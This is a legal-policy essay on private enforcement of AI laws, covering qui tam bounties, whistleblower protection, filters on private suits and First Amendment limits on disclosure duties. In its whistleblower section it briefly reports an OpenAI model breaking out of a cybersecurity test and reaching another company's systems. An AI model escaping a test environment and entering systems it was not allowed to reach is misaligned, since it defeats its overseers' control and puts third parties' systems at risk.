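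Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, accused her employer and several other companies of exaggerating how ill their Medicare patients were to collect higher payments. In September 2024 a federal judge in Florida dismissed her suit, ruling that a relator acts as a federal officer without being properly appointed. It was the first modern decision to strike down the False Claims Act's qui tam provisions on this ground.

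The Eleventh Circuit unanimously reversed that ruling on September 1, 2026. Seyfarth's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) reports the court's reasoning that relators are not officers because they do not hold a "continuing" position. Four other federal appeals courts had already rejected similar challenges. But the Eleventh Circuit sent the Vesting and Take Care arguments back to the trial judge, according to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026).

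Relators can therefore still sue anywhere in the country as of December 2026, but the dispute isn't over. The Third Circuit heard all three arguments in the Janssen appeal in March. In September, Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* listed challenges as still pending in the Third and Fifth Circuits, and no ruling on them appears to have followed. Three Supreme Court justices have expressed interest in the question.

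The Justice Department appealed the Florida ruling, although it opposes the NAACP's suit. These positions are easier to reconcile because the government has much more control over a qui tam case than over a suit like the NAACP's, including the power to have it dismissed. A federal AI bounty would be safer from an Article II challenge if Congress gave the government the same powers. State legislatures have more freedom because Article II does not apply to them.

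### What an AI bounty would need

Some AI cases would need no new law. The Justice Department already uses the False Claims Act against contractors that knowingly violate cybersecurity requirements (Department of Justice, *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*). If a developer sold a model to a federal agency and falsely certified that it had run the safety tests in the contract, an employee could bring a similar case. If the agency paid $20 million and a court found that the untested model was worth $2 million less than that, triple damages would be $6 million, and an employee whose case the government joined would receive $900,000 to $1.5 million.

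If a developer's violation of its safety framework doesn't involve a government contract, the government loses no money, so the reward would have to come from a civil penalty. California's Private Attorneys General Act already lets employees sue over workplace violations for penalties the state could have collected, and since 2024 they have kept 35% of the money.

Under the present AI laws, that share would be too small to offset what many of the best-informed insiders could lose. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A relator who received 30% of New York's maximum fine for a first violation would get $300,000,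 less than a sixth of what Kokotajlo stood to lose. Under the first version of New York's law, which set fines of up to $10 million, the relator could have received $3 million.

The legislature could set the fine as a percentage of revenue, as the EU AI Act does, which would raise it without repeating the patent law's mistake. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, a 3% fine would be $15 million, and a 20% share of that fine would be $3 million. Judges would still have to reserve such fines for serious violations.

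They would also need a different materiality test, because materiality under *Escobar* depends on whether the government would have paid, and no state pays a developer to publish a framework. The test could instead be whether the truth would have changed how a regulator or outside auditor assessed the risk. Skipping a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons would probably meet that standard, while leaving a release date off a web page would not.

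Keeping complaints under seal would suit AI cases because a complaint might describe a security weakness that others could exploit. But a sealed investigation can last for years. The Janssen case, which concerns conduct from 2006 to 2014, was still on appeal in 2026. Most AI models would be out of use long before a case that slow ended, so the attorney general would need the power to seek an urgent court order during the investigation.

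A bounty might also encourage employees to let a violation grow, or to collect evidence for a lawsuit instead of telling the company's safety team. A legislature could reduce the award if a whistleblower delays unreasonably, and protect it if they report internally first.

Congress or a state could also pay for tips without letting anyone sue. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, pays 10% to 30% of the money it collects when a tip leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work* reports that the program received more than 52,000 tips in its first ten years and paid over $1.1 billion to 214 people. These figures don't show whether the program deterred fraud. A tip program would avoid the standing and Article II problems and prevent nuisance suits, but an insider would get nothing if the agency ignored the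 tip. If a state copied the SEC's threshold, a first violation of the New York or Illinois law couldn't qualify by itself, because the fine can't exceed $1 million.

### Protection without payment

The AI whistleblower laws and bills mainly try to reduce what an employee loses by speaking up. California's SB 53 lets an employee sue over retaliation, but only for an injunction and lawyers' fees. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. According to Capitol Releases, it would let an employee who suffered retaliation get her job back, recover lost pay and receive compensation for other harm. Neither the California law nor the federal bill offers whistleblowers a reward.

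The bill would also protect more kinds of warnings than SB 53, which protects warnings about danger only if the risk is catastrophic. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the bill covers reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even when nobody has broken a law. They give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. An employee who had warned the government about that risk beforehand might have had no protection under current law.

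Congress has not passed the bill, as far as published accounts show. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the yearly defense bill. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026)), but the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, was still campaigning for the AI protections. A separate bipartisan bill from October would protect people who report wrongdoing at companies the FTC oversees (Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026)).

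A bounty couldn't replace these protections, because it pays only when a company has broken a law and owes money for it. An engineer who warns that a lawful release is dangerous would have no penalty to share. Protections attached to a bounty law may not help her either. Jackson also sued Ventavia for retaliation under the False Claims Act, but the court found that she hadn't adequately alleged any activity the act protects, or that Ventavia knew of it. The act protects employees who try to stop fraud against the government, but she had complained to the FDA about how a vaccine trial was run.

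## Filters that legislatures put on private suits

Congress responded to the patent-label suits by taking away almost everyone's right to bring them. More often, legislatures keep the right to sue and add a filter, such as a warning period or a cap on damages. A filter can fail by letting trivial suits through or by stopping serious ones. The second failure is harder to notice because nobody counts the cases that lawyers decide not to file.

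The table lists the main filters. A *safe harbor* protects a company from liability, or lowers its penalty, if it took specified steps to comply.

| Filter | What it stops | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and cure | Suits over problems that a company fixes once warned | Lets companies ignore the law until someone warns them |
| Certificate of merit | Invented violations | Lets through real violations that harm nobody |
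| Government takeover or dismissal | Suits that officials think weak or harmful | Can stop suits that embarrass officials, and does little if nobody reads the complaints |
| Materiality test | Violations that would not have changed anyone's decision | May need a trial, so small companies settle first |
| Cap on damages | Ruinous claims over repeated minor violations | Also makes serious violations cheaper |
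| Safe harbor for good faith | Suits over slips by careful companies | May reward a compliance program that exists only on paper |
| Limits on who may sue | Suits by people who go looking for violations | Leaves nobody to sue when a violation affects everyone equally |
| Fees for defendants who face baseless claims | Suits with no legal or factual basis | Lets through claims that are correct but trivial |

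### Officials as gatekeepers

Officials who know an industry could in principle admit the serious suits and turn away the rest. Stephenson (2005), in *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement*, argues that agencies should have much more say over which private suits the law allows. When a federal statute doesn't clearly create or rule out a private right of action, he would let the agency in charge decide whether one exists. The agency could then allow suits over one duty but not another, and revise those decisions as it learned from the results.

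The proposal extended the *Chevron* doctrine, under which federal judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The U.S. Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024, so Congress would now have to give an agency this power expressly. A state legislature could do the same. Only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties under California's SB 53, for example, but the legislature could amend the law to let a state office decide which private suits to allow. The office could then allow suits over ignored safety frameworks and refuse suits over omitted release dates.

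In *Agencies as Litigation Gatekeepers*, Engstrom (2013) examines why real agencies fall short of this ideal. They may lack the staff or expertise to judge cases, they may grow too close to the industry, and politicians may pressure them. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission is a weak gatekeeper for job discrimination suits. A worker must file a complaint with the commission before suing, but can generally sue even if it finds nothing wrong. Engstrom would end this routine processing of complaints and give the commission real control over a new kind of suit against systemic discrimination.

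An AI office would face all three problems. It would be new and small, it would probably hire from the few companies it regulates, and the Justice Department's attempt to stop the NAACP's suit against xAI suggests that it could face political pressure. One safeguard would be to let a suit proceed unless officials object in writing, with reasons that a judge can review. An understaffed office then couldn't block suits by doing nothing.

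### Expiration dates on card receipts

A 2003 federal law forbids shops from printing more than the last five digits of a customer's card number, or the expiration date, on a receipt. For a willful violation, a customer can collect $100 to $1,000 without proving any loss. A shop that willfully gave such receipts to 100,000 customers would owe at least $10 million.

The rule took full effect in December 2006, and customers filed hundreds of suits almost immediately. Many of the shops had shortened the card number but left the expiration date on the receipt. Congress found that none of these suits alleged harm to anyone's identity, and that shortening the number alone was enough to prevent fraud.

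The Credit and Debit Card Receipt Clarification Act of 2007, which became law in June 2008, declared that a shop had not acted willfully if its only mistake was printing the card's expiration date on receipts before the act became law. The act left the ban on printing the date in place, and customers could sue over later receipts.

Federal judges then did much of the filtering through the standing rules, which require a concrete injury. In 2016 the Seventh Circuit dismissed a diner's claim against a Wisconsin restaurant that had printed his card's expiration date on a receipt, because he had noticed it at once and nobody else had seen the receipt. In 2020 the Eleventh Circuit threw out a $6.3 million settlement with the chocolate maker Godiva, which had printed too many digits of customers' card numbers. Some plaintiffs moved to state courts, but in *Fausett v. Walgreen* in November 2025,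 the Illinois Supreme Court also required a concrete injury for these claims. There seems to be no published measure of how compliance changed, though a shop could fix all its future receipts by updating its terminals.

Congress could write a narrow filter because it knew which half of the rule protected people. It could have worked this out in 2003, before anyone spent money on legal fees. The drafters of an AI law could likewise decide in advance which omissions from a launch report matter.

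### Fingerprints, faces and voices in Illinois

Plaintiffs filed only about two suits a year under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act from 2008 to 2016, according to Maatman and Riley in *VIDEO – DMCAR Trend #4*, a commentary by two lawyers who defend companies. Filings rose after *Rosenbach* let people sue without showing any injury beyond a violation of the act. Fensom, Lehmann and colleagues (2025) counted 12 federal cases in 2018 and 173 in 2020 in *The Who, Why, and Where of Biometric Privacy Litigation*. Just over half of the 909 federal cases they examined involved fingerprints, and manufacturers and retailers were the defendants in 44%. Many of the suits concerned time clocks that employees operated with a fingerprint.

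Latrina Cothron worked for the hamburger chain White Castle, which required employees to scan their fingerprints to use its computers. In *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court ruled by four votes to three that the company broke the law once per scan rather than once per employee. Insurance Journal's *Illinois Supreme Court* (2023) reported White Castle's estimate that damages for 9,500 workers could exceed $17 billion, which is about $1.8 million per worker.

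The majority thought companies would have "little incentive to course correct" if later violations cost them nothing, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) Update*. The majority also said that judges could award less than the full amount and that the legislature could change the law. White Castle settled in 2024 for about $9.4 million, or roughly $1,000 per worker, the amount the law sets for a single negligent violation. The per-scan rule was therefore mainly a threat, but a company deciding whether to go to trial could not be sure that a judge would reduce the award.

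In August 2024, the legislature limited damages to one recovery per person for repeated scans by the same method. An employee who clocks in and out 250 days a year scans a finger 500 times. At the negligent rate, those scans could have cost the employer $500,000, and now cost at most $1,000. The majority's worry about incentives is still partly justified, since an employer that has already scanned its whole staff without consent owes nothing more for continuing, though it does owe $1,000 for each new hire it scans without consent.

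Beecher Local's *IL biometrics privacy reforms apply to past cases, too* (2026) describes a surge of filings in the months between the legislature's vote and the governor's signature. Filing early did not avoid the new limit in federal court. In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit ruled in *Clay v. Union Pacific* that the limit covers cases that were already pending, as DLA Piper's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA's 2024 Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) explains.

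Maatman and Riley count 362 suits in 2022, 417 in 2023, 427 in 2024 and 150 in 2025, a 65% drop from 2024. Privacy World's *2025 Year in Review* (2025) reports at least 100 class actions for 2025, which is consistent with their count. Settlements fell less, from $206 million to $136.6 million, according to Legal Newsline (2026).

The cap probably caused much of the decline, but not all of it. That February, a specialist told Insurance Journal (2025) that filings had already dropped as companies came into compliance, and lawyers quoted in Lexology's *BIPA complaints fall after 2024 amendment, but privacy risks remain* (2025) also saw other causes. Maatman and Riley think many of the lawyers who left BIPA litigation turned to California's 1967 wiretapping law, which offers $5,000 per violation and is now used by plaintiffs against ordinary website tracking software. A cap in one statute may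 therefore simply move template suits to another.

The suits that remain look more substantial. Pierson's *Illinois' Newly Tamed Biometric Privacy Law Still Has Teeth* reports a new surge of cases in 2026, including some against Microsoft and Walmart. The plaintiffs' firm BLB&G (2026) describes recent suits accusing Meta, Google and NVIDIA of training AI models on voiceprints taken from public recordings, and Paul Hastings' *Double Trouble* describes two against the AI notetaking apps Fireflies.ai and Otter.ai. A per-person cap does little to protect these defendants. A model trained on a million Illinois voices could still cost its developer $1 billion, while a factory with 80 employees and a time clock owes at most $80,000 if it was only negligent.

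### Did the biometric suits change anything?

Clearview AI built a face-recognition service from billions of photographs copied from the web. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued it under the Illinois law in 2020. In the 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop offering its database to most private companies nationwide, and to stop selling access to any Illinois government body, including the police, for five years. No other American law had produced limits this broad on the company.

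In March 2025 a judge approved a very different settlement in a separate class action on behalf of people in Clearview's photographs. It gives the class a 23% stake in Clearview, worth about $52 million at the time. More than twenty attorneys general had objected, partly because the deal placed no meaningful restrictions on what Clearview does. The settlement also gives the victims a financial interest in the growth of the company they sued. Both suits relied on the same statute. The deals differed because the ACLU wanted Clearview to change its conduct, while the class lawyers needed money from a company that had little.

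Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a suit over its photo-tagging feature, and a judge approved the settlement in early 2021. That November, Facebook said it would shut down the feature worldwide and delete more than a billion face templates. It cited public concern and unclear regulation, so the suit was probably one cause among several.

In Texas, only the attorney general can enforce the state's biometric law. Texas filed its first suit under the law against Meta in 2022, more than a decade after passing it, and settled for $1.4 billion in 2024. The settlement shows that a public enforcer can win more from one very large company than private plaintiffs did. But Texas took no action against other companies for years, while Illinois plaintiffs sued thousands.

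It's less clear what those thousands of suits achieved. Most employers could comply by handing out a consent form and then scanning the same fingerprints as before. The form gives workers notice, and perhaps a chance to object, but doesn't make a stolen fingerprint less dangerous.

### Workplace penalties in California

Under California's Private Attorneys General Act (PAGA), which lets employees sue on the state's behalf, the usual penalty before 2024 was $100 per employee per pay period. An employer with 200 workers and 26 pay periods a year could owe $520,000 for one kind of pay stub mistake. An employee who had suffered one violation could also sue over others that had affected only her colleagues. *PAGA Early Evaluation Conference Procedure, Practice, and Impact* (Burdick, Cheng and Lambden, 2026) reports a median court-awarded penalty of $229,500.

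Employers gathered support for a ballot measure to repeal the act, and the threat produced a compromise in 2024. CalChamber's *PAGA Reform 2024* (2025) lists the new limits:

- An employer that took "all reasonable steps" to comply before receiving a complaint pays at most 15% of the penalty, or $78,000 in the example.
- An employer that cures the violation through an early conference pays at most $15 per employee per pay period, and nothing if it had also taken those steps.
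- The penalty for some pay-stub omissions is at most $25 if the employee could easily find the missing information elsewhere on the stub.

Employees can now generally sue only over violations they suffered themselves. Employees represented by certain nonprofit legal-aid lawyers may still sue under the old, broader rule, apparently because the legislature trusted organizations that don't depend on fees to choose reasonable cases.

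CalChamber says employers have responded with more audits and training. The claim comes from four law firms that represent employers and includes no count of audits or violations. The more measurable results are modest. The state's early-resolution process collected $916,000 for workers in its first year, or about $100 for each notice employees filed.

PAGA notices have barely fallen since the reform. *The 2025 to 2026 PAGA Trend Update*, from the consulting firm Ankura, counts 9,437 in the year before the reform, 8,971 in the next year and 8,762 in the year to June 2026. Even that small decline is misleading, because lawyers rushed to file under the old rules in June 2024, which raised the first count. Ankura's sample also shows no drop in settlement values. Duane Morris' *VIDEO – DMCAR Trend #10* reports a record high of about 9,981 notices for calendar 2025. Its figure may be higher than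 Ankura's because it also counts amended notices.

Lower penalties had little effect on the template business, and the state's records suggest why. The California Labor and Workforce Development Agency's *Initial Statement of Reasons in Support of Proposed Regulatory Action* (2026) reports that five law firms filed 24% of the notices in the fiscal year to June 2025. One firm sent 222 notices and reported only five lawsuits, and another sent 230 and reported ten. Some firms may have sued without telling the agency, although the law requires them to tell it. But the agency thinks many use the notice to get a quick individual settlement plus fees. Such a settlement depends on the cost of a defense, which the reform lowered much less than it lowered the penalties.

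Boilerplate notices also defeat the other filters, because officials can't tell which notices are serious and an employer can't cure a violation that the notice doesn't describe. When the agency ordered lawyers to correct defective notices in 178 cases, they filed amended ones in 134 and dropped the PAGA claims in the other 44. Asking for facts removed about a quarter of the cases. Some of those workers may have had good claims and careless lawyers, but a lawyer with a real violation to describe could easily have amended the notice.

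The agency now wants to make this routine. As of August 2026, its proposed rules would let it flag a defective notice and give the employee up to 30 days to correct it. They would also add scrutiny for any lawyer who files 100 notices in a year or any firm that files 200 (California Workplace Law Blog, *LWDA Reworks Proposed PAGA Regulations*, 2026).

The rules also address *reverse auctions*, in which several employees sue the same employer under PAGA and the employer settles with whichever one accepts the least. That settlement may end the stronger cases. Under the August version, anyone who wants to add new claims after reaching a settlement must explain how they investigated those claims. An AI law that let anyone sue would need a similar protection, since a developer could otherwise arrange a cheap settlement with a friendly or incompetent plaintiff.

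### Approved organizations in Europe

Under the European Union's Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, only organizations that a member state has approved can bring collective actions for consumers. To sue in another member state, an organization must be a nonprofit, have done consumer-protection work for at least a year, and be independent of people with a commercial interest in the case. Approved organizations can seek an injunction, compensation for consumers, or both. Judges can dismiss plainly unfounded cases early.

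The AI Act is on the directive's list of laws, so these organizations can sue over violations that harm consumers' collective interests, even though the act gives individuals no right to sue. No court appears to have ruled on such a suit over the act's disclosure duties, most of which began to apply only in August 2026.

The best-known collective case about AI so far relied mainly on data protection law. In May 2025 a German consumer organization, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked a court in Cologne for an urgent injunction to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court refused within a month, finding at that preliminary stage that Meta had a legitimate interest in using the data. The case challenged the training itself rather than a defect in a notice, and an American lawyer working for fees would have had little reason to bring it.

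Losers usually pay the winner's costs in Europe, which discourages serious cases most. In the earlier example of the missing release date, a loser-pays rule cuts the company's expected cost of a trial from $50,000 to $35,000, but the company still saves money by settling for $10,000. In the example of the secretly ignored framework, the plaintiff had a one-in-four chance of winning and could expect $125,000 more than the case cost. If the developer also spends $500,000 on lawyers, loser-pays adds $375,000 to the plaintiff's expected costs, so the plaintiff can expect to lose money by suing. The American rule in *Christiansburg* avoids this because plaintiffs pay the defendant's legal fees only when their claims are baseless.

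### Which filters to use, and when to allow a cure

Requiring plaintiffs to state specific facts at the start seems to remove the most trivial claims with the least harm to serious ones. An employee who has seen a developer skip a required test can describe it in a page, while a firm that sends 400 template notices can't describe 400 workplaces. The main risk is to outsiders who suspect a hidden violation but can't yet prove it, so the rule should require only facts that a plaintiff could reasonably have before a judge orders the company to open its files.

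Penalties that depend on the type of violation are nearly as good, provided lawyers' fees follow the same scale. In the missing-date example, the damages were already zero, but the company still settled to avoid legal costs, so a statute would have to deny fees as well as damages for listed minor violations. A materiality test is more flexible than a list but costs more to apply, so it suits large claims better than small ones. Requiring plaintiffs to show personal injury would be the most damaging filter for frontier AI, since it would block nearly every suit over an ignored safety framework.

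A right to cure works well for honest mistakes, but it can make waiting to be caught cheaper than obeying the law. Suppose a developer would have to spend $200,000 a year on the testing and writing for a safety framework, and there is a one-in-five chance each year that someone notices if the framework is missing. If the developer can escape all liability by doing the work after a warning, waiting has an expected cost of only $40,000 a year. To make waiting at least as expensive as complying, the law would have to charge $800,000 for the delay on top of the $200,000 for the work, since a one-in-five chance of paying $1 million has an expected cost of $200,000.

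PAGA includes part of such a charge. An employer that wants to cure must generally pay workers up to three years of unpaid wages, with interest. A company can't repay the public for a year without a safety framework, so an AI law would need a fixed charge for each month of delay. It could instead allow a free cure only once, or only to companies that had made a documented effort to comply. California's consumer privacy law guaranteed companies 30 days to fix a violation before the attorney general could act, until a voter-approved change ended that guarantee in 2023.

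Letting companies fix violations without penalty most tempts them to delay compliance when it is expensive, violations are hard to see and the fix is quick. They have little reason to delay adding a missing release date, which is easy to add and easy to spot, so allowing a penalty-free fix does little harm. A cure period makes no sense for an incident report due within 72 hours, because a regulator who learns of a dangerous failure two months late has already lost the chance to respond.

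## Free-speech limits on disclosure duties

Legislatures choose most of the filters on private suits, but they cannot remove the First Amendment's limits on disclosure laws. The amendment protects the right to stay silent as well as the right to speak, so a company accused of leaving out a warning can argue that the state had no right to require one. If judges agree, the duty becomes hard for anyone to enforce, including the attorney general.

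### Three levels of review

In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio discipline a lawyer for advertising that clients who lost would owe no legal fees without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. Under *Zauderer*, a state may make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial public interest and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws survive this test, according to *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026).

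If a disclosure isn't factual and uncontroversial, judges usually apply a stricter test from *Central Hudson* (1980), another commercial speech case. The state must then show that its rule directly advances a substantial interest and demands no more than necessary. If the speech isn't commercial, judges apply *strict scrutiny*, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law, and few laws meet that standard.

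*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made the lenient test harder to rely on. California required licensed pregnancy centers, many of which oppose abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The notice was true, but the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice described the state's services instead of the centers' own and because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". The Court also noted that the state could have advertised its services itself.

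Unlicensed centers had to disclose only that they were unlicensed. The Court rejected this requirement too, because California hadn't shown a real need for the notice and a center might have had to print it in as many as 13 languages on every advertisement. But the majority said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings, or factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

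### Acrylamide and the burden of litigation

Acrylamide forms in potatoes, grain products and coffee when people fry, bake or roast them. California put it on the Proposition 65 list in 1990, twelve years before researchers found it in food. It causes tumors in rats and mice at about 500 times the dose Americans typically eat, but studies of people have found no consistent link between acrylamide in food and cancer. Private enforcers sent almost 1,000 notices about acrylamide between 2015 and October 2020.

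CalChamber sued the attorney general in 2019 to stop lawsuits over cancer warnings for acrylamide in food. In March 2021 a federal judge barred everyone, including private enforcers, from filing new ones until the case was over. The attorney general accepted the order, but the Council for Education and Research on Toxics (CERT), a private enforcer that had joined the case, appealed. CERT lost in the Ninth Circuit in *California Chamber of Commerce v. Council for Education and Research on Toxics* (2022).

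The appeals court agreed that CalChamber would probably win. Reputable scientists disagreed about the danger, which made the warning controversial. The trial judge had also reasonably found the warning misleading. It described acrylamide as "known to the State of California to cause cancer", but the state must list a chemical even if the evidence comes only from animals.

The third reason was the burden of private litigation. Enforcers could challenge any wording except the state's, so most food companies had to either repeat a statement they thought was false or risk an expensive lawsuit.

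Private enforcement also helped CalChamber establish standing in *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (E.D. Cal. 2025). The state argued that no CalChamber member had shown that it had to post a warning, since the law exempts foods with very little acrylamide. Judge Daniel Calabretta replied that the threat of a suit compelled even exempt companies to post warnings, because a company has to prove that it is exempt. If only the attorney general could sue, the state might have answered that public prosecutors would not sue over exempt foods.

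After CalChamber sued, enforcers sent another 686 notices, filed 92 lawsuits and reached 90 settlements. The warning turned out to be unconstitutional, but companies kept settling, probably because a free-speech defense costs far more than a typical settlement. CalChamber, a business association with more than 13,000 members, needed over five years to win on free-speech grounds. Small companies that receive template complaints can't count on the First Amendment to protect them in time.

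California rewrote the warning twice during the case. The last version let a company quote one agency's finding, such as that acrylamide is "probably carcinogenic to humans". Judge Calabretta accepted that each sentence was true but found that together they implied the food would raise shoppers' risk of cancer, a claim scientists still dispute. In May 2025 he declared the acrylamide warning requirement for food unconstitutional and permanently barred the state from enforcing it against CalChamber's members.

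### Glyphosate and cell phones

The Ninth Circuit had already rejected a warning for glyphosate, the main ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup, in *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023). The World Health Organization's cancer agency considers glyphosate a probable carcinogen, but the EPA considers it unlikely to cause cancer. California offered a warning that included both opinions. The majority still thought the warning conveyed that glyphosate was unsafe and that it favored one side of an unresolved debate.

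California had weaker scientific support for the glyphosate warning than for the acrylamide warning. ArentFox Schiff's *Ninth Circuit Affirms that Businesses Have First Amendment Rights* quotes the court's objection to warnings about a risk "never confirmed by any regulatory body". But a state can lose even when federal experts support its warning. The EPA and the federal toxicology program both agreed with the cancer agency that acrylamide probably or likely causes cancer in humans. Calabretta discounted their findings because they concerned a *hazard*, meaning that a substance can cause cancer at some dose, while shoppers would read the warning as describing a *risk*, the chance of cancer from the amount in their food.

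The Ninth Circuit had upheld a more modest notice under *Zauderer* in 2019. Berkeley, California, required phone shops to tell customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal limits allow. Calabretta distinguished the case because the notice referred to existing federal guidelines without claiming that phones cause cancer or any other particular harm.

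### Whom to sue when anyone can enforce the law

A company that wants to challenge a law before anyone enforces it normally sues the official who would enforce it. If only the attorney general can bring cases, a court order against that office prevents enforcement. But if anyone can sue, the order doesn't stop anyone else, and the company can't name every possible plaintiff as a defendant.

Texas exploited this problem in 2021 with SB 8, which banned most abortions after about six weeks, barred state officials from enforcing the ban and let almost anyone sue a provider for at least $10,000. In *Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court held that clinics couldn't block the law in advance by suing the attorney general, a state judge or a court clerk. It allowed a narrow claim against licensing officials, but the Texas Supreme Court soon ended that claim too. The U.S. Supreme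 Court also said a federal court can't issue an injunction against "any and all unnamed private persons" who might sue.

The 2021 acrylamide order seems to have done that, since it covered all private enforcers although only CERT had joined the case. An appeals panel temporarily suspended the order's ban on private suits, and enforcers sent 120 notices in those few months. A different Ninth Circuit panel later upheld the ban but declined to decide whether the order covered too many people.

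Five judges objected when the full Ninth Circuit refused to rehear *California Chamber of Commerce v. CERT* (2022). Judge Marsha Berzon argued that the First Amendment also protects the right to go to court. A company can ask a judge to dismiss a suit that violates its rights, but in her view a court shouldn't threaten people with contempt for filing a reasonable case just because it predicts they will lose. In a footnote on *Whole Woman's Health*, she wrote that federal courts can't bar unnamed private enforcers from suing, even when the attorney general also enforces the law.

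The 2025 injunction binds the attorney general, the state's agents, anyone "in privity" with them (sharing their legal interest closely enough to be bound too) and anyone acting in concert with them. It doesn't mention private enforcers, but DLA Piper's *Federal court declares Proposition 65 warnings for acrylamide in food unconstitutional* (2025) interprets it as covering them. After *Whole Woman's Health*, it is doubtful that the injunction binds an enforcer who never took part in the case. A company sued over acrylamide today could cite Calabretta's ruling in its defense, but enforcers usually file in California's state courts, which don't have to follow a lower federal court's interpretation of the Constitution.

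Private enforcement gives companies a better argument against a disclosure law but makes it harder for them to block the law in advance. New York and Illinois let only the attorney general enforce their frontier laws, so one successful federal suit against that official could produce an order that blocks a duty before anyone enforces it. If either state also allowed citizen suits, those suits might still be possible after such an order, though developers could cite them as evidence that the law is unduly burdensome.

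### xAI and X Corp.

xAI sued California's attorney general at the end of December 2025, days before AB 2013's training-data duty took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argues that the state is compelling it to speak, taking its property without payment and enforcing a law too vague to follow.

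Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March 2026 to block the law while the case continued. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, he considered the summaries likely commercial speech because they help people compare AI models on the market, so strict scrutiny did not apply. He seemed inclined to see them as factual and uncontroversial, but he didn't apply *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court has used it only in cases about misleading advertising. He applied *Central Hudson* instead and found it too early to tell whether the law demanded more than necessary.

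xAI's evidence was thin. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's complaint that the company relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals". But he also wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning in the end, as MLex (2026) reports. If other judges follow his approach, states will have to justify even dull factual disclosures in some detail.

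According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026, and had not ruled by November 28. The disclosure duty remains in force. Judge Danielle Forrest, who had dissented when her colleagues suspended the ban on private acrylamide suits, asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, supports the state and argues in a brief, summarized on its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) page, that courts should apply a relaxed standard of review to requirements to disclose accurate information about commercial products.

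A win for xAI might not end private suits over AB 2013. xAI asked for an order against only the attorney general and his staff, and its free-speech claim covers only its own disclosures. The order wouldn't bind a customer who sued another developer under the Unfair Competition Law, though that developer could rely on the court's reasoning.

The Ninth Circuit's earlier decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is more worrying for safety laws. X challenged a California law that made large platforms report how they handled categories of content such as hate speech, racism and misinformation. The trial judge applied *Zauderer*, but the appeals court decided that the reports weren't commercial speech, applied strict scrutiny and blocked that part of the law. The judges suggested that a state could still make platforms publish their terms of service and existing moderation policies.

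In another 2024 case, the court blocked a California requirement that online services assess the risk of their products exposing children to harmful content and plan how to reduce it. The court objected that the law required businesses to "opine on" that risk. Frontier developers could object on similar grounds to assessing catastrophic risks.

xAI also sued Colorado in April 2026 over its law on algorithmic discrimination, again relying heavily on the First Amendment, as PPC Land reports. The Justice Department joined the case against Colorado two weeks later. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, counts the case as the first win for the department's AI Litigation Task Force. A developer that challenges a state frontier law may therefore hope for federal help.

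### Facts and judgments about AI

Sokhansanj and Arnold think judges may be informally distinguishing disclosures that explain how a product works from disclosures that make a company call its product harmful. They advise legislatures to ask for facts about a product and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed question.

A notice that a chatbot is an AI should be among the easiest duties to defend, because it describes the product the customer is using and nobody seriously disputes that the chatbot is software. An operator could still object to the burden, as the unlicensed pregnancy centers did. A one-line notice at the start of a conversation would probably survive, but a long state-written paragraph after every few messages might not. The release date and supported languages in a model's launch report are similarly plain facts.

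By contrast, a law that made developers label their models "may help terrorists build biological weapons" would resemble the acrylamide warning. Experts disagree about how much help current models give, and the label would present a possible hazard as a risk. The state would be safer requiring developers to publish which biological tests they ran and the results, since readers could draw their own conclusions.

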